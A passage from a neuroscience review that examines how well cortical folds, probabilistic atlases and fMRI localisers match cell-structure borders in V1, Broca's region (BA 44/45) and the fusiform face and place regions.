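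Fischl and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference. The folds vary more at the front of the brain. BA 17 is connected to few other areas, while 44 and 45 are connected to many, and these connections may influence where an area ends up. The border between 44 and 45 is also much subtler in the tissue, but they argue that this cannot explain the larger errors, because a statistical test located all the borders. However, that test is weaker where the layers change gradually, so part of the 7 to 9 mm error may come from the histology.

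None of these predictions used brain activity. The brains were postmortem and were aligned by shape alone. The 2.7 mm is therefore the error in predicting anatomy from anatomy, and does not directly measure the accuracy of fMRI.

### From folds to activity

Hinds, Polimeni and colleagues (2009), in *Locating the functional and anatomical boundaries of human primary visual cortex*, added activity measurements to the comparison. They first tested the fold-based atlas of V1 against the stained sections used by Fischl and colleagues. The predicted border was on average 2.5 mm from the histological one. The atlas had not been built from these brains, but the researchers did use them to choose the probability, 0.8, above which a point counted as part of V1.

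A small average distance can still leave a large error in size. In one left hemisphere, V1 covered 2,437 square millimetres according to the sections and 3,515 according to the atlas, or 44% more. Across the ten left hemispheres, the atlas overestimated the total area by 15%, while in the right hemispheres the totals almost matched. Fischl and colleagues had suggested that doctors might infer a person's visual acuity from the folds, since acuity is related to the size of V1. An error of 44% would make that inference unreliable for an individual.

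The team then mapped V1 with fMRI in ten living volunteers and compared the functional border with the one the atlas predicted from each person's cortical folds. The two borders were again 2.5 mm apart on average, about the width of one voxel. Hinds and colleagues conclude that researchers no longer need a functional scan to find V1 in healthy adults.

The evidence is good for that practical purpose, but it does not show that the functional and anatomical borders coincide, because nobody saw the volunteers' stripes. The comparison also covered only the part of V1 that represents the central 10 degrees around the point of gaze, where V1's position varies least between people. The atlas's error could also hide a real gap. If independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, a true separation of 1 mm would raise the measured distance only from 2.5 to about 2.7 mm.

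### Two borders in the same mouse

A direct test requires both borders from the same animal, and *An extended retinotopic map of mouse cortex* describes such a test. The researchers used mice whose neurons carried a fluorescent protein that brightens when a cell is active. They filmed the cortex through a small window in the skull while a checkerboard bar swept across the animal's view, and located the functional border of V1 where the map of the visual field reverses.

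In ten of the mice, the protein was mainly in neurons of layer IV and the upper part of layer V. These layers made V1 glow more brightly than its surroundings even at rest, so the team could see a border based on cell structure in the same camera view, without having to cut the tissue and realign it with the film. The two borders were 120 ± 38 micrometres apart at the one point the team measured, on the side of V1 furthest from the midline.

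Other methods gave larger gaps. When the team stained sections from four mice for cytochrome oxidase, an enzyme involved in energy production, the gap was 312 ± 88 micrometres. Two comparisons of group averages gave 236 and 180 micrometres. The team also recorded individual neurons through a microscope to check whether the camera had blurred the functional border. In these recordings, the map reversed 30 micrometres closer to the tissue border than it had on camera, which would reduce the smallest gap from 120 to about 90 micrometres.

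Random error would not put the tissue border on the same side of the functional border every time, so a real separation is the better explanation. The size of the separation is less certain, because the team in the ten-mouse comparison drew the tissue border where the glow fell below a threshold, and a different threshold would have moved the border.

If the separation is real, the two borders are different boundaries, and better instruments would measure the gap between them more precisely but would not close it. The human comparison would have missed a gap this small, because even at 312 micrometres it is less than a seventh of the width of a 2.5 mm voxel. The gap could be larger in humans, since their brains are much larger than those of mice.

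*Functional ultrasound imaging of deep visual cortex in awake nonhuman primates* gives weaker evidence of a similar mismatch in monkeys. The response to the lower part of the vertical midline lay deeper in a groove than the expected border between V1 and V2, and it filled a zone instead of forming a line. But the researchers located the anatomical border from landmarks, so the mismatch may be due to inaccurate landmarks for that animal.

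### Whether other areas are as favourable

V1 is one of the few areas that have a sharp boundary in the tissue, a functional boundary that researchers can find without examining the tissue, and a stable position relative to a major fold. That fold, the calcarine sulcus, is one of the first to form, at about 16 weeks of gestation, and V1 becomes distinguishable under the microscope about a month later.

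Of these, the tissue edge is the one that scans show least often. *Myelin densities in retinotopically defined dorsal visual areas of the macaque* reports no sharp changes in myelin that would let researchers draw most borders from the scan alone. Distinctive tissue also does not guarantee a predictable position. Fischl and colleagues point out that V5, the motion area, myelinates early in development, as primary areas do, but its position relative to the folds does not appear to be stable.

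Folds may help locate functional areas in more places than researchers once thought. Williams, Hoyos and colleagues (2026), in *Sulcal pleating captures functional boundaries in human visual cortex*, found four small ridges hidden inside a groove of the parietal lobe in 33 adults. Each ridge overlapped a particular border between two visual maps in 79% to 97% of hemispheres, though these figures are generous because touching at a single point counted as overlap. In 42 other people aged 7 to 20, the ridges predicted the positions of the maps about as well as an existing probabilistic atlas did. Williams and colleagues also compared the ridges with areas defined by cell structure, but took those areas from the Julich-Brain atlas, not from the participants' own tissue.

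Researchers have compared activity and tissue in the same animals outside V1. Oishi, Berezovskii and colleagues (2024), in *Inferotemporal face patches are histo-architectonically distinct*, used fMRI to find patches of cortex that respond to faces in two macaques, and later stained the same brains. One patch contained more cytochrome oxidase than the two others they examined. The difference was weaker when they took the patches' positions from a group of five other monkeys, since the group positions overlapped the animals' own patches with average Dice coefficients of only 0.22 to 0.58 per hemisphere. They compared the staining within the patches but did not look for a change in the tissue at the edges, so their result leaves open whether a face patch is an anatomical area or part of a larger one.

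## Broca's region: where landmarks, activity and cell structure disagree

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca told the Anthropological Society of Paris that the left frontal lobe was the seat of speech. The region now named after him lies on the inferior frontal gyrus, the lowest of the long folds on the side of the frontal lobe. Small grooves divide it into the pars opercularis at the back and the pars triangularis in front, which researchers often use to locate BA 44 and BA 45. Using folds in a similar way works well for V1, but in Broca's region they predicted the histological borders with errors of 7 mm in the left hemisphere and 9 mm in the right. Researchers also still disagree about whether the region is specialised for language.

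### BAs 44 and 45 in ten brains

Published maps of Brodmann areas 44 and 45 differ considerably in the size and extent of both areas. These differences could reflect variation between brains or in how anatomists drew the borders. In *Broca's region revisited*, Amunts, Schleicher and colleagues (1999) mapped both areas in ten brains, using a statistical test to place the borders and reduce the influence of the anatomists' judgment.

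The borders did not consistently follow the grooves, and the volume of BA 44 varied between people by up to a factor of ten. This difference in size limits how much overlap any simple alignment can achieve. If one person's BA 44 lay entirely inside another's that was ten times as large, their Dice coefficient would be 2 × 1 / (1 + 10), or 0.18.

The cell structure of each area also varied more between people than it differed between the two areas in one brain. In an invented example, cell bodies fill 15% of BA 44 and 17% of BA 45 in one person, and 18% and 20% in another. The first person's BA 45 is then closer to the second person's BA 44 than to the second person's BA 45. An anatomist could not reliably identify a small tissue sample by comparing it with a reference brain, and would need to find where one area changes into the other in the same brain.

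BA 44 was larger on the left in all ten brains. If either side were equally likely to be larger, this would happen only about once in a thousand times. BA 45 showed no such asymmetry. Amunts and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry in BA 44 could be an anatomical basis for the left hemisphere's dominance in speech, but they had no record of the donors' brain activity to compare it with.

Broca's region may also contain more than two areas. In *Development of an anatomo-functional model of Broca's region*, a doctoral thesis from Düsseldorf, Fedorchenko (2026) divides area 44 into posterior and anterior parts (44p and 44a) and area 45 likewise (45p and 45a). Fedorchenko studied ten brains with a strict version of the border test, in which a border had to reach a significance level of 0.001 after correction, appear in at least three adjacent sections and hold for at least three block sizes.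 In one of the ten, BigBrain, Fedorchenko marked the areas by hand on 53 sections and trained a neural network to fill in the rest.

This is at least the fourth way of subdividing the region. Von Economo and Koskinas described three areas there in 1925, and a 2016 map based on imaging has five. In 2010 the same Düsseldorf and Jülich researchers proposed four areas based on the densities of neurotransmitter receptors. That scheme also divides BA 45 into front and back parts, but it divides BA 44 into upper and lower parts. Both divisions of BA 44 could be real, since receptors and cell bodies are different properties of the tissue. But a result reported for 44a can't be matched to an area in the receptor map.

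### Overlaying scans on other people's tissue

Researchers who want to link a function to one of these areas usually overlay their scans on a probabilistic map. Amunts, Weiss and colleagues (2004) helped develop this method in *Analysis of neural mechanisms underlying verbal fluency in cytoarchitectonically defined stereotaxic space*. They used fMRI data from 11 volunteers who had silently produced words from given categories. In some conditions the volunteers searched their memory for members of a category (semantic fluency), and in others they recited an overlearned sequence, such as the days of the week. The researchers then warped the scans to the same reference brain as the ten brains mapped in 1999, overlaid the activity on probabilistic maps of BAs 44 and 45, and compared its strength in the two areas.

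Left BA 44 and left BA 45 were both active during the task. Semantic fluency, compared with overlearned sequences, involved left BA 45 more than left BA 44. Amunts and colleagues conclude that BA 45 contributes more to the semantic side of language and that BA 44 is probably involved in high-level speech planning. The experiment supports the claim about BA 45 more directly, because the conditions differed in how much semantic search they required. The role proposed for BA 44 is an interpretation of activity shared by both conditions.

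The method's main weakness is that the scanned brains and the dissected brains came from different people. A point might, for example, belong to BA 45 in six of the ten donated brains, to BA 44 in three and to neither in one. An atlas would label it BA 45. If the same proportions held among the 11 volunteers, it would lie in BA 45 in about seven of them, in BA 44 in three and outside both areas in one. The overlay cannot show which volunteers those seven are, or whether the activity at that point came mainly from them. The errors may partly cancel when activity is spread over many points, so a broad difference between the areas is more believable than the label of a single peak.

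A scan that could find BAs 44 and 45 in each living person would remove this weakness. Jakobsen, Liem and colleagues (2018), in *Automated individual-level parcellation of Broca's region based on functional connectivity*, tried to locate them using resting fMRI from 101 people. BAs 44 and 45 differ in their connections to the temporal and parietal lobes, so activity in each should rise and fall with activity in different places. A computer compared the pattern of shared activity at each point with a template for each area and with templates for about 18 other networks, gave more weight to points in the expected location, and assigned each point to the best match.

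The results overlapped closely with hand-drawn labels, which Jakobsen and colleagues call the gold standard. But researchers had drawn those labels from the same people's connectivity data, and the labels had also supplied the templates and the expected locations. The close overlap therefore shows that a computer can reproduce the researchers' judgment. The comparison with histology was less direct. The average map for all 101 people was consistent with the average map from the donated brains, but averages can agree even when individual borders are wrong. If the method placed the border 5 mm too far forward in half the people and 5 mm too far back in the rest, the average position would still be correct.

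### Anatomical maps or individual functional regions

In 2009 Evelina Fedorenko and Nancy Kanwisher argued that studies of language were giving unclear results because researchers combined data from different people by anatomical position, even though the position of functional regions varies between people. They said language researchers should instead define these regions separately in each person, as vision researchers did with the fusiform face area.

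Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) supplied the localiser needed for this in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*. It mainly contrasts sentences with lists of pronounceable non-words. A volunteer might read "THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG" in one block and "BOKER DESH HE THE DRILES LER CICE FRISTY'S" in another. Both involve reading and the sounds of words, but only the sentence has word meanings that combine into a larger meaning. Researchers have since applied the same contrast to language models.

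The contrast may be flawed because sentences are more interesting than nonsense. In the first experiment, 12 people simply read, so greater alertness could have raised the response to sentences. In the second, 13 people also had to say whether a particular word or non-word had just appeared. Non-words are harder to remember, so this task should have drawn more effort to them and biased the response in their favor. The activations looked similar in both experiments. A third experiment, with 12 people, added spoken material. The team found 13 candidate language regions, each present in at least 80% of the participants, and needed only 15 to 20 minutes of scanning per person. Regions defined individually were also more selective than they appeared in a standard group analysis of the same data.

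Yosef Grodzinsky, a linguist who preferred to locate language with probabilistic maps of cell structure, rejected both the diagnosis and the remedy in *The Picture of the Linguistic Brain* (2010). He held that the existing results were "stable and clear" if researchers sorted them by the right linguistic distinctions. On this view, much of the apparent disagreement arises because experiments give different language tasks the same name. *Brain and Language* summarises the point by saying that variation between people comes partly from the tasks, not only from anatomy. Grodzinsky also argued that language areas differ from high-level visual areas in their fine anatomy, so the method's success in vision was no reason to expect it to work for language.

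Another advantage of the anatomical approach is that cell structure does not depend on an experimenter's choice of task, so it could show that two laboratories using different tasks had activated the same area. A functional region can't serve as an independent standard because its definition includes a task. Fedorenko and colleagues also designed the sentence contrast broadly, to capture word meaning and sentence structure together, whereas Grodzinsky wanted to separate particular grammatical operations.

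Campbell and Tyler raise a related objection in *Language-related domain-specific and domain-general systems in the human brain*. They object that the localiser defines the language system as whatever responds to the contrast, and that even a simple memory task activates general-purpose regions. They are therefore not surprised that the resulting "language network" extends into the right frontal and parietal lobes. The 2010 experiments partly address this, since the activations looked similar without the memory task. They do not address the objection about definition, because a region that responds more strongly to sentences than to non-words may still contain several parts with different functions.

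Fedorenko and Kanwisher's best reply to Grodzinsky came from a dispute about whether sentences activate Broca's region. Corianne Rogalsky and Gregory Hickok had questioned this because group analyses often showed no frontal effect. In *Some Regions within Broca's Area Do Respond More Strongly to Sentences* (2011), Fedorenko and Kanwisher found that the effect was also mostly absent when they averaged their participants. But when they analyzed the same data individually, almost every participant showed a strong frontal response for the same contrast. Only the analysis changed, so a difference in tasks can't explain the discrepancy.

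The anatomical approach is vulnerable to this problem because researchers don't have the participants' brain tissue, so they have to choose the same points in everyone. Grodzinsky's argument would be stronger if researchers could find each participant's own BA 44.

Researchers who locate language areas by activity also need group maps, because they cannot run a localiser on the participants of old studies. *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* combines individual localiser scans from 806 people to estimate how likely any point is to belong to the language network. It is a probability map like those of BAs 44 and 45, but it records activity instead of cell structure, and its sample is 80 times as large. The localiser has also become much quicker, and a version from May 2026 takes three and a half minutes (*A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer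 for the language network*).

### Neighbours with opposite responses

Averaging is especially harmful in Broca's region because the language voxels lie next to domain-general ones. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, scanned 40 people with the version of the localiser that includes a memory test. Within BAs 44 and 45, they selected the voxels that responded more to sentences and, separately, those that responded more to non-words, the harder condition. They then measured both sets of voxels during hard and easy versions of six other tasks, each performed by 13 to 16 people. Three of these, the Stroop task and two interference tasks, required people to suppress a habitual response.

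The table gives the hard response minus the easy one, in percentage points of signal change. Asterisks mark the increases that were statistically significant.

| Task | Language voxels, BA 45 | Language voxels, BA 44 | General voxels, BA 45 | General voxels, BA 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | −0.02 | −0.004 | 0.49* | 0.22* |
| Memory for locations | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.46* | 0.27* |
| Memory for digits | −0.04 | 0.28* | 0.11 | 0.32* |
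| Interference, first version | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.24* | 0.31* |
| Interference, second version | −0.20 | −0.005 | 0.49* | 0.40* |
| Stroop | 0.08 | 0.28* | 0.40* | 0.33* |

The general-purpose voxels responded to difficulty in almost every task, whether it involved numbers, places or words, while the language voxels in BA 45 did not respond to difficulty in any of them. The language voxels in BA 44 responded to difficulty in the digit and Stroop tasks, possibly because both involve verbal material, so "language-selective" describes the BA 45 voxels better. General-purpose voxels surrounded the language voxels, and at least 90% of participants had each type.

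Suppose that voxels in the language region respond 0.4 points more to sentences than to non-words, and respond equally to the easy and hard versions of a memory task. Suppose also that voxels in the neighbouring general-purpose region respond 0.4 points less to sentences than to non-words, and 0.4 points more to the hard memory task than to the easy one. A researcher averages the responses of ten people at one fixed point, which falls in the language region in some of them and in the general-purpose region in the others.

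| People whose language region includes the point | Average, sentences minus non-words | Average, hard minus easy memory task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.20 |

If the point responds to language in seven people out of ten, the group average makes it appear to handle both language and memory, although it does both in no individual. If it responds to language in only five, the language effect disappears from the average, much as it did in the group analyses that Rogalsky and Hickok relied on.

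The same pattern appears in real data. *The Extended Language Network* used localiser scans from 772 people to compare individually defined regions with fixed regions from standard atlases, and found that the fixed regions were less selective for language. It attributes this to choosing voxels by position, which includes some that do not respond to language and others that belong to the neighbouring general-purpose network and respond to the memory task. Fedorchenko's thesis searched a database of more than 4,000 imaging publications for activity within the four new areas and found general cognitive involvement in all of them. Imaging papers mostly report peaks from group averages, so averaging would produce that result even if each person's regions were sharply specialised.

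Better alignment can correct for regions that sit in slightly different places in different people, but not for regions that some people lack. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* reports that four of ten intensively scanned people had an additional language patch further up the frontal lobe, inside territory that group maps assign to a general-purpose network. The patches responded to language and not to a spatial memory task, while neighbouring voxels did the opposite. The researchers tested regions of the same size and position in the other six people and found no preference for language.

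In *Broca's Area Is Not a Natural Kind*, Fedorenko and Blank (2020) conclude that researchers should stop asking what Broca's area does. They argue that the region is not a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects a real division in nature, because it contains parts of two separate systems, the language network and the general-purpose "multiple demand" network. They would restate claims about the region in terms of those networks. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that damage to the region will usually affect both systems, so patients with Broca's aphasia, the speech disorder associated with such damage, are likely to have mixed symptoms.

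### A test of better fold alignment

Poor alignment of the folds might still cause some of the blurring. Standard methods stretch every brain to fit one average pattern, even though a groove that is continuous in one person may be split into three in another. In *Motifs of brain cortical folding from birth to adulthood*, Guo, Suliman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better fit would help. Using scans of 1,110 young adults, they grouped hemispheres with similar folding, with 30 templates for each of three large divisions of the cortex, and aligned each hemisphere to others like it.

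The new alignment made the average folds visibly sharper. If function followed the folds, activity from different people should also have overlapped more. Guo and colleagues tested this with language, motor, social and working-memory tasks, measuring how strongly a group's activity concentrated in the same places. In the frontal lobe, the concentration was significantly lower than with the standard method for all four tasks. The same was true of the parietal and occipital lobes. The new alignment did better in only one of the twelve cases, working memory in the temporal lobe.

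People with more similar folds had slightly more similar patterns of activity. The correlation between the two similarities was 0.068 to 0.104, depending on the lobe. With so many pairs of people to compare, this is clearly different from zero, but it corresponds to about 1% of the variation or less.

The standard method may have been hard to improve on because it used a template from MSMSulc, an alignment procedure. According to *The Impact of Traditional Neuroimaging Methods on the Spatial Localization*, its developers had tuned MSMSulc to align functional areas better by fitting the folds less tightly. A close fit to irregular folds can pull functional areas out of place, which would explain why overlap fell rather than staying the same. The same source reports that when researchers aligned brains by the features of cortical areas instead of by folds, the folds lined up less well, and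 the average spread in their position rose from about 5.5 to 6.2 mm.

Guo and colleagues tested whole lobes, so their result does not give an error for Broca's region specifically. It is also compatible with the success of folds as landmarks for V1. Guo and colleagues suggest that early folds are under stronger genetic control and develop together with the primary areas, while later folds, which are common in the frontal lobe, depend more on mechanical forces and the environment.

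### Reading a report of "BA 44 activation"

Folds are a poor guide to both the tissue borders of BA 44 and the location of activity in the frontal lobe. Tissue and activity could still agree with each other if both shift together from person to person. The language region might even follow a histological border exactly without anyone having seen it. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language region crosses the border between BAs 44 and 45, but they took that border from a standard template, for lack of a better option, and they leave open whether their regions match subdivisions of the tissue. Fedorchenko's four areas are obvious candidates for such subdivisions, but testing them would require a localiser scan and, after death, stained sections from the same person.

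When a paper reports activation in BA 44 from a group average and an atlas, a reader can infer that activity peaked at a position in standard space that belonged to BA 44 in some share of the dissected brains. That share may be small. Fedorchenko counted a peak as a possible match for an area at a probability of 0.2, or two brains in ten. New maps can also change the label for the same data. When Fedorchenko used them to check peaks from three published language studies, some peaks originally placed in BA 44 fit better in 6r1, a neighbouring premotor area. All three studies came from one laboratory, which Fedorchenko chose partly because its work fitted well with this kind of mapping, so they are a weak test of the new areas' functions.

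Even a correct anatomical label would not identify the function, because BA 44 contains both language voxels and general-purpose ones. A localiser scan of the same participants would reveal more about the function than a more precise border. Activity in Broca's region also does not show that speech depends on it. Fedorchenko cites neurosurgeons with decades of experience mapping the brain during operations, who report that they can remove the region without major permanent effects on speech. In electrode recordings that the thesis compares with the new maps, most of the activity during speech was outside BAs 44 and 45, in the premotor cortex.

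## The fusiform gyrus: several functional regions inside one anatomical area

The fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, runs from the occipital lobe into the temporal lobe. The gyrus and the grooves beside it contain the fusiform face area and regions that respond to places, bodies and written characters. These regions appear on roughly the same folds in most people, and anatomists have mapped the cell structure underneath. Comparing activity with tissue is therefore more likely to work here than in Broca's region, although it still requires combining data from different people's brains.

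### Finding the regions

Rosenke, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex*, used a typical localiser to map the visual regions of 19 adults. The volunteers saw faces, places, bodies, characters (numbers and made-up words) and objects in four-second blocks of eight images. They pressed a button whenever a scrambled picture appeared, a task meant to keep their attention. For each category, the researchers compared the response with the average response to the other four. They kept the points where the difference passed a statistical threshold and accepted the clusters of these points that lay in anatomically plausible places. When two clusters for the same category ran together, the researchers separated them where the difference was weakest.

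| Region | Location | Left | Right | Either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior face region | Middle of the fusiform gyrus, outer side | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Posterior face region | Further back on the same gyrus | 17 | 15 | 19 |
| Body region | Groove on the outer edge of the gyrus | 14 | 13 | 17 |
| Posterior word region | Further back in the same groove | 16 | 5 | 17 |
| Place region | Groove on the inner edge of the gyrus | 18 | 19 | 19 |

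The numbers are counts of people out of 19. Many researchers also describe an anterior word region, mainly in the left hemisphere. The fusiform face area, once treated as a single region, appears in the table as two.

Face and place regions respond to more than the categories they are named after. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, face regions also prefer curved shapes and warm colours and lie in cortex that represents the centre of the visual field, while place regions prefer straight edges and represent the periphery. These properties go together in adults, so it is hard to tell which of them organises the cortex. A localiser that contrasts faces with houses varies several of them at once.

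### Twelve living people and eleven dissected brains

The standard comparison of these regions with cell structure is *The Cytoarchitecture of Domain-specific Regions in Human High-level Visual Cortex* (Weiner, Barnett and colleagues, 2017). It uses four areas, FG1 to FG4, that do not appear on Brodmann's map. FG1 and FG2 lie towards the back of the fusiform gyrus, and FG3 and FG4 lie in front of them. The mid-fusiform sulcus, a shallow groove along the gyrus, separates FG1 and FG3 on the inner side from FG2 and FG4 on the outer side. Anatomists in Germany had located the borders with the grey-level-index procedure in eleven donated brains, mapping each area in ten of them.

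At Stanford, other researchers scanned 12 people aged 19 to 44. Neither team saw the other's definitions, so nobody could adjust a doubtful border to improve the match. The Stanford team defined each person's regions from ten localiser runs on one day and measured their responses in two more runs on another day. The second day's runs provided a held-out test of how strongly each region preferred its category, but not of where the regions were. The comparison with tissue used the positions from the first day.

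The researchers aligned the two sets of brains by their folds and made a probabilistic map of each area. They used a leave-one-out test to choose how many donated brains must have an area at a given point for that point to count as part of the area. In this test, researchers build the map from all the brains but one, use it to predict the area in the remaining brain, and repeat this for every brain. Rosenke, Weiner and colleagues (2017) also applied the test to these areas in *Data on a cytoarchitectonic brain atlas*.

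They scored each prediction with the Dice coefficient, which doubles the overlap and divides it by the combined size of the predicted and actual areas. Suppose the area covers 800 points in the brain left out, and the other nine brains give these invented predictions:

| Brains that must agree | Points predicted | Points shared with the actual area | Dice coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 1,600 | 760 | 0.63 |
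| 3 of 9 | 900 | 640 | 0.75 |
| 7 of 9 | 300 | 290 | 0.53 |

The loosest rule covers almost the whole area but also includes a great deal of other cortex. Under the strictest rule, nearly all the included points belong to the area, but most of the area is left out. Thresholds of 0.3 to 0.4 gave the best predictions in the real data, and Weiner and colleagues used 0.3. Where two areas still overlapped, the researchers assigned each shared point to the area found there in more brains.

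### How well the regions fit the areas

The main result is the share of each person's functional region that fell inside each area. The table gives the average and standard deviation across people.

| Functional region | Area | Share of the region inside the area |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior face region | FG4 | 81 ± 24% |
| Body region | FG4 | 79 ± 25% |
| Anterior word region | FG4 | 77 ± 25% |
| Place region | FG3 | 75 ± 11% |
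| Posterior face region | FG2 | 49.5 ± 24% |
| Posterior word region | FG2 | 40 ± 18% |

Weiner and colleagues conclude that each functional region is "largely restricted" to one area. That description is fair for the first four rows, but in the last two, at least half of the region lay outside the area.

They put chance at 20 to 25% by pairing functional regions with areas at random. If a region lies entirely within the four areas, its shares add up to 100%, so they average 25% wherever the region is. This standard is easy to beat, because any compact patch of cortex that is small compared with the areas will usually fall mostly inside one of them, whether or not its function is related to the tissue. A harder test would have compared each region with randomly placed patches of the same size.

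The separation of faces from places has stronger support than the comparison with chance. The same study also analyzed every voxel in FG3 and FG4, without first defining any regions. On average, voxels in FG3 responded more strongly to places and voxels in FG4 to faces, whether the comparison was with one other category or with all of them. The face result agrees with recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 84 patients, in which the face response was by far the largest on the outer side of the gyrus in the right hemisphere (*Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition*).

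Weiner and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse, projecting the average face and place regions onto the stained sections. The cell layers differed between the two positions. At the face region's position, for example, layer III contained a prominent band of medium to large pyramidal cells. A difference was to be expected, because the positions fell in FG4 and FG3, which anatomists had already separated by their layers in the same brains. Nobody knows whether the donors' own face regions were at those positions.

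### Inferring function from the area

The shares in the table show how well a functional region predicts the anatomical area. The area predicts the functional region much less well, because FG4 is large and contains several regions. Its average surface is 957 square millimetres, while a face region covers about 268. If 81% of the anterior face region lies in FG4, that part covers about 217 square millimetres, or 23% of FG4. Someone who guesses that a point in FG4 prefers faces will therefore be right less than one time in four, compared with about four times in five for someone who guesses FG4 from a point in the anterior face region.

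The Dice coefficient would not have shown this difference because it is symmetric in the two sets. Here it is about 0.35, and with regions of these sizes it could not exceed 0.44 even if the whole face region lay inside FG4.

*Human visual cortex is organized along two genetically opposed hierarchical gradients* (Gomez, Zhen and Weiner, 2019) contrasts early visual areas, where function and tissue match nearly one to one, with FG4, which contains several functional regions.

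Weiner and colleagues suggest that the regions in FG4 share a cell structure because they perform similar computations on different kinds of image. For instance, faces, bodies and words tend to involve the centre of the visual field, while places tend to involve the periphery. They also acknowledge that the regions may differ in ways a cell-body stain would not show, such as their connections or neurotransmitter receptors. *White matter connections of human ventral temporal cortex are organized by cytoarchitecture* reports that connections in this part of the brain vary with category as well as with cell structure, which fits the second possibility. FG4 may turn out to be several areas, because the border test can miss gradual changes and researchers have already used receptor densities to divide other areas that looked uniform in cell structure.

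Researchers can still use FG4 to narrow a search. *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* used FG4 from an atlas to examine limb responses on the underside of the brain, because the limb region consistently lies there. This works as long as the study measures the response to limbs, since a general rise in FG4's activity could come from the face or word region instead.

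### One face region, two, or as many as seven

If FG2 and FG4 each contain a face region, most people should have two on the fusiform gyrus. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants*, checked this by hand in 1,053 young adults. They found two face regions in 95.44% of the 2,106 hemispheres. A gap separated the two regions in 68.76% of all hemispheres, and they touched in 26.69%. The gap averaged 5.9 mm, and the regions' strongest points were 22.7 mm apart on average.

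The 95% figure depends partly on how the researchers identified and counted regions. They used a low threshold to avoid creating artificial gaps, and labelled regions by where earlier studies had placed them relative to the folds. They applied the same rule to divide a continuous strip in two. A hemisphere could be scored as having none, one or two regions, but not three. Rosenke and colleagues scanned 19 people and found the anterior face region in 28 of 38 hemispheres, so at most 74% of hemispheres could have had both face regions.

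Chen and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the two regions are distinct. On average, the posterior region is thinner and more myelinated, and it responded more selectively to faces in a separate task. But these averages would also differ if the cortex changed gradually from back to front, and the researchers found no sharp boundary in thickness or myelin between the regions in individual people. The gap between the regions is stronger evidence. In repeat scans of people with two separate regions, the gap responded most strongly to bodies, so it was not just a weaker part of one long face region.

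Chen and colleagues cite causal evidence from electrical stimulation, which made it hard for patients to name faces when applied to the anterior region and distorted how faces looked when applied to the posterior region. *Gyral Crowns Contribute to the Cortical Infrastructure of Human Face Processing*, by Willbrand, Kelly and colleagues, compared 22 people who had lifelong difficulty recognising faces with 25 controls. Only the anterior region was smaller in the people with this difficulty, and its size correlated with performance on a face memory test. An earlier study cited by Chen and colleagues found that the posterior region was more closely linked to behaviour, so it is not settled which region's size matters more.

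Gao, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *A genuine interindividual variability in number and anatomical localization of face-selective regions*, did not fix the number of regions in advance. They showed 25 people a rapid stream of pictures, with a burst of faces every nine seconds, and looked for voxels whose signal rose and fell at that rate. They did not smooth the data, and counted each group of connected voxels as one cluster. People had one to seven clusters, averaging 3.4, on the underside of the right hemisphere, including parts of the occipital and anterior temporal lobes. They identified exactly one anterior and one posterior face region in the right fusiform gyrus of only one person.

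Some of the conflict arises because Chen and colleagues count two touching regions separately, while Gao and colleagues count them as one. But the regions touched in only 30% of right hemispheres in the larger study, too few to explain a failure in 24 of 25 people. The comparison pictures may also matter. Gao and colleagues compared faces with animals, scenes and objects, and cortex that prefers bodies might still respond more to faces than to those. When they tested four more people and removed every voxel that responded selectively to limbs, the number of clusters in the fusiform gyrus did not change, but four people is a small sample.

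Noise probably doesn't explain all the variation. The number of clusters still varied when Gao and colleagues selected the same volume of face-responsive tissue in everyone. In the larger study, patterns of face responses were more alike in identical twins than in fraternal twins, a difference that random error would not produce. The two-region scheme is a useful average, but it may misclassify regions in some people's brains.

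### Comparing a tissue border with arbitrary ones

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the border between FG2 and FG4 separates face clusters better than a border drawn without regard to tissue. They took the real border from an atlas and drew five arbitrary lines across the fusiform gyrus at different distances from the front. For each border they calculated an index that would be 0 if no cluster crossed it and 1 if every cluster did.

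The arbitrary borders scored about 0.5. The FG2/FG4 border did worse in both hemispheres, so it separated the clusters less well than lines with no anatomical meaning. The results were similar when the researchers ignored crossings in which at least 80% of a cluster lay on one side. The FG3/FG4 border did better than the arbitrary ones, especially in the left hemisphere, but that comparison is less fair because the arbitrary lines ran across the gyrus while the FG3/FG4 border runs along it.

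This is a more demanding control than the random pairing used by Weiner and colleagues. It casts doubt on the claim that the two face regions lie in different areas but does not refute it, because, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the participants' own borders might separate the clusters neatly. If the true border ran down the middle of a 5.9 mm gap, an atlas border misplaced by more than 3 mm would cut into one of the regions. Even for V1, the most predictable area, the typical error between two people was 2.7 mm. The test therefore shows that the atlas border is too unreliable to use for locating the boundary between the two face regions.

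### Tissue and activity from different people

Weiner and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own study. They compared each living person's functional regions with a group map of the tissue, and the group's functional regions with each donor's tissue, but they never compared structure and function in the same person. They consider some error unavoidable until someone can measure cell structure in the living brain.

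As a rough calculation, suppose a square face region of 268 square millimetres, about 16 mm wide, lay entirely inside the person's FG4 with one side along the border. An atlas border misplaced by 3 mm would put 19% of the region outside, enough to explain why only 81% of the anterior face region fell inside FG4. The same error could also make a region that crosses the border appear to lie entirely inside FG4. For the posterior face region, only an error of about 8 mm would explain why half of it fell outside FG2, and that is as large as the errors in Broca's region.

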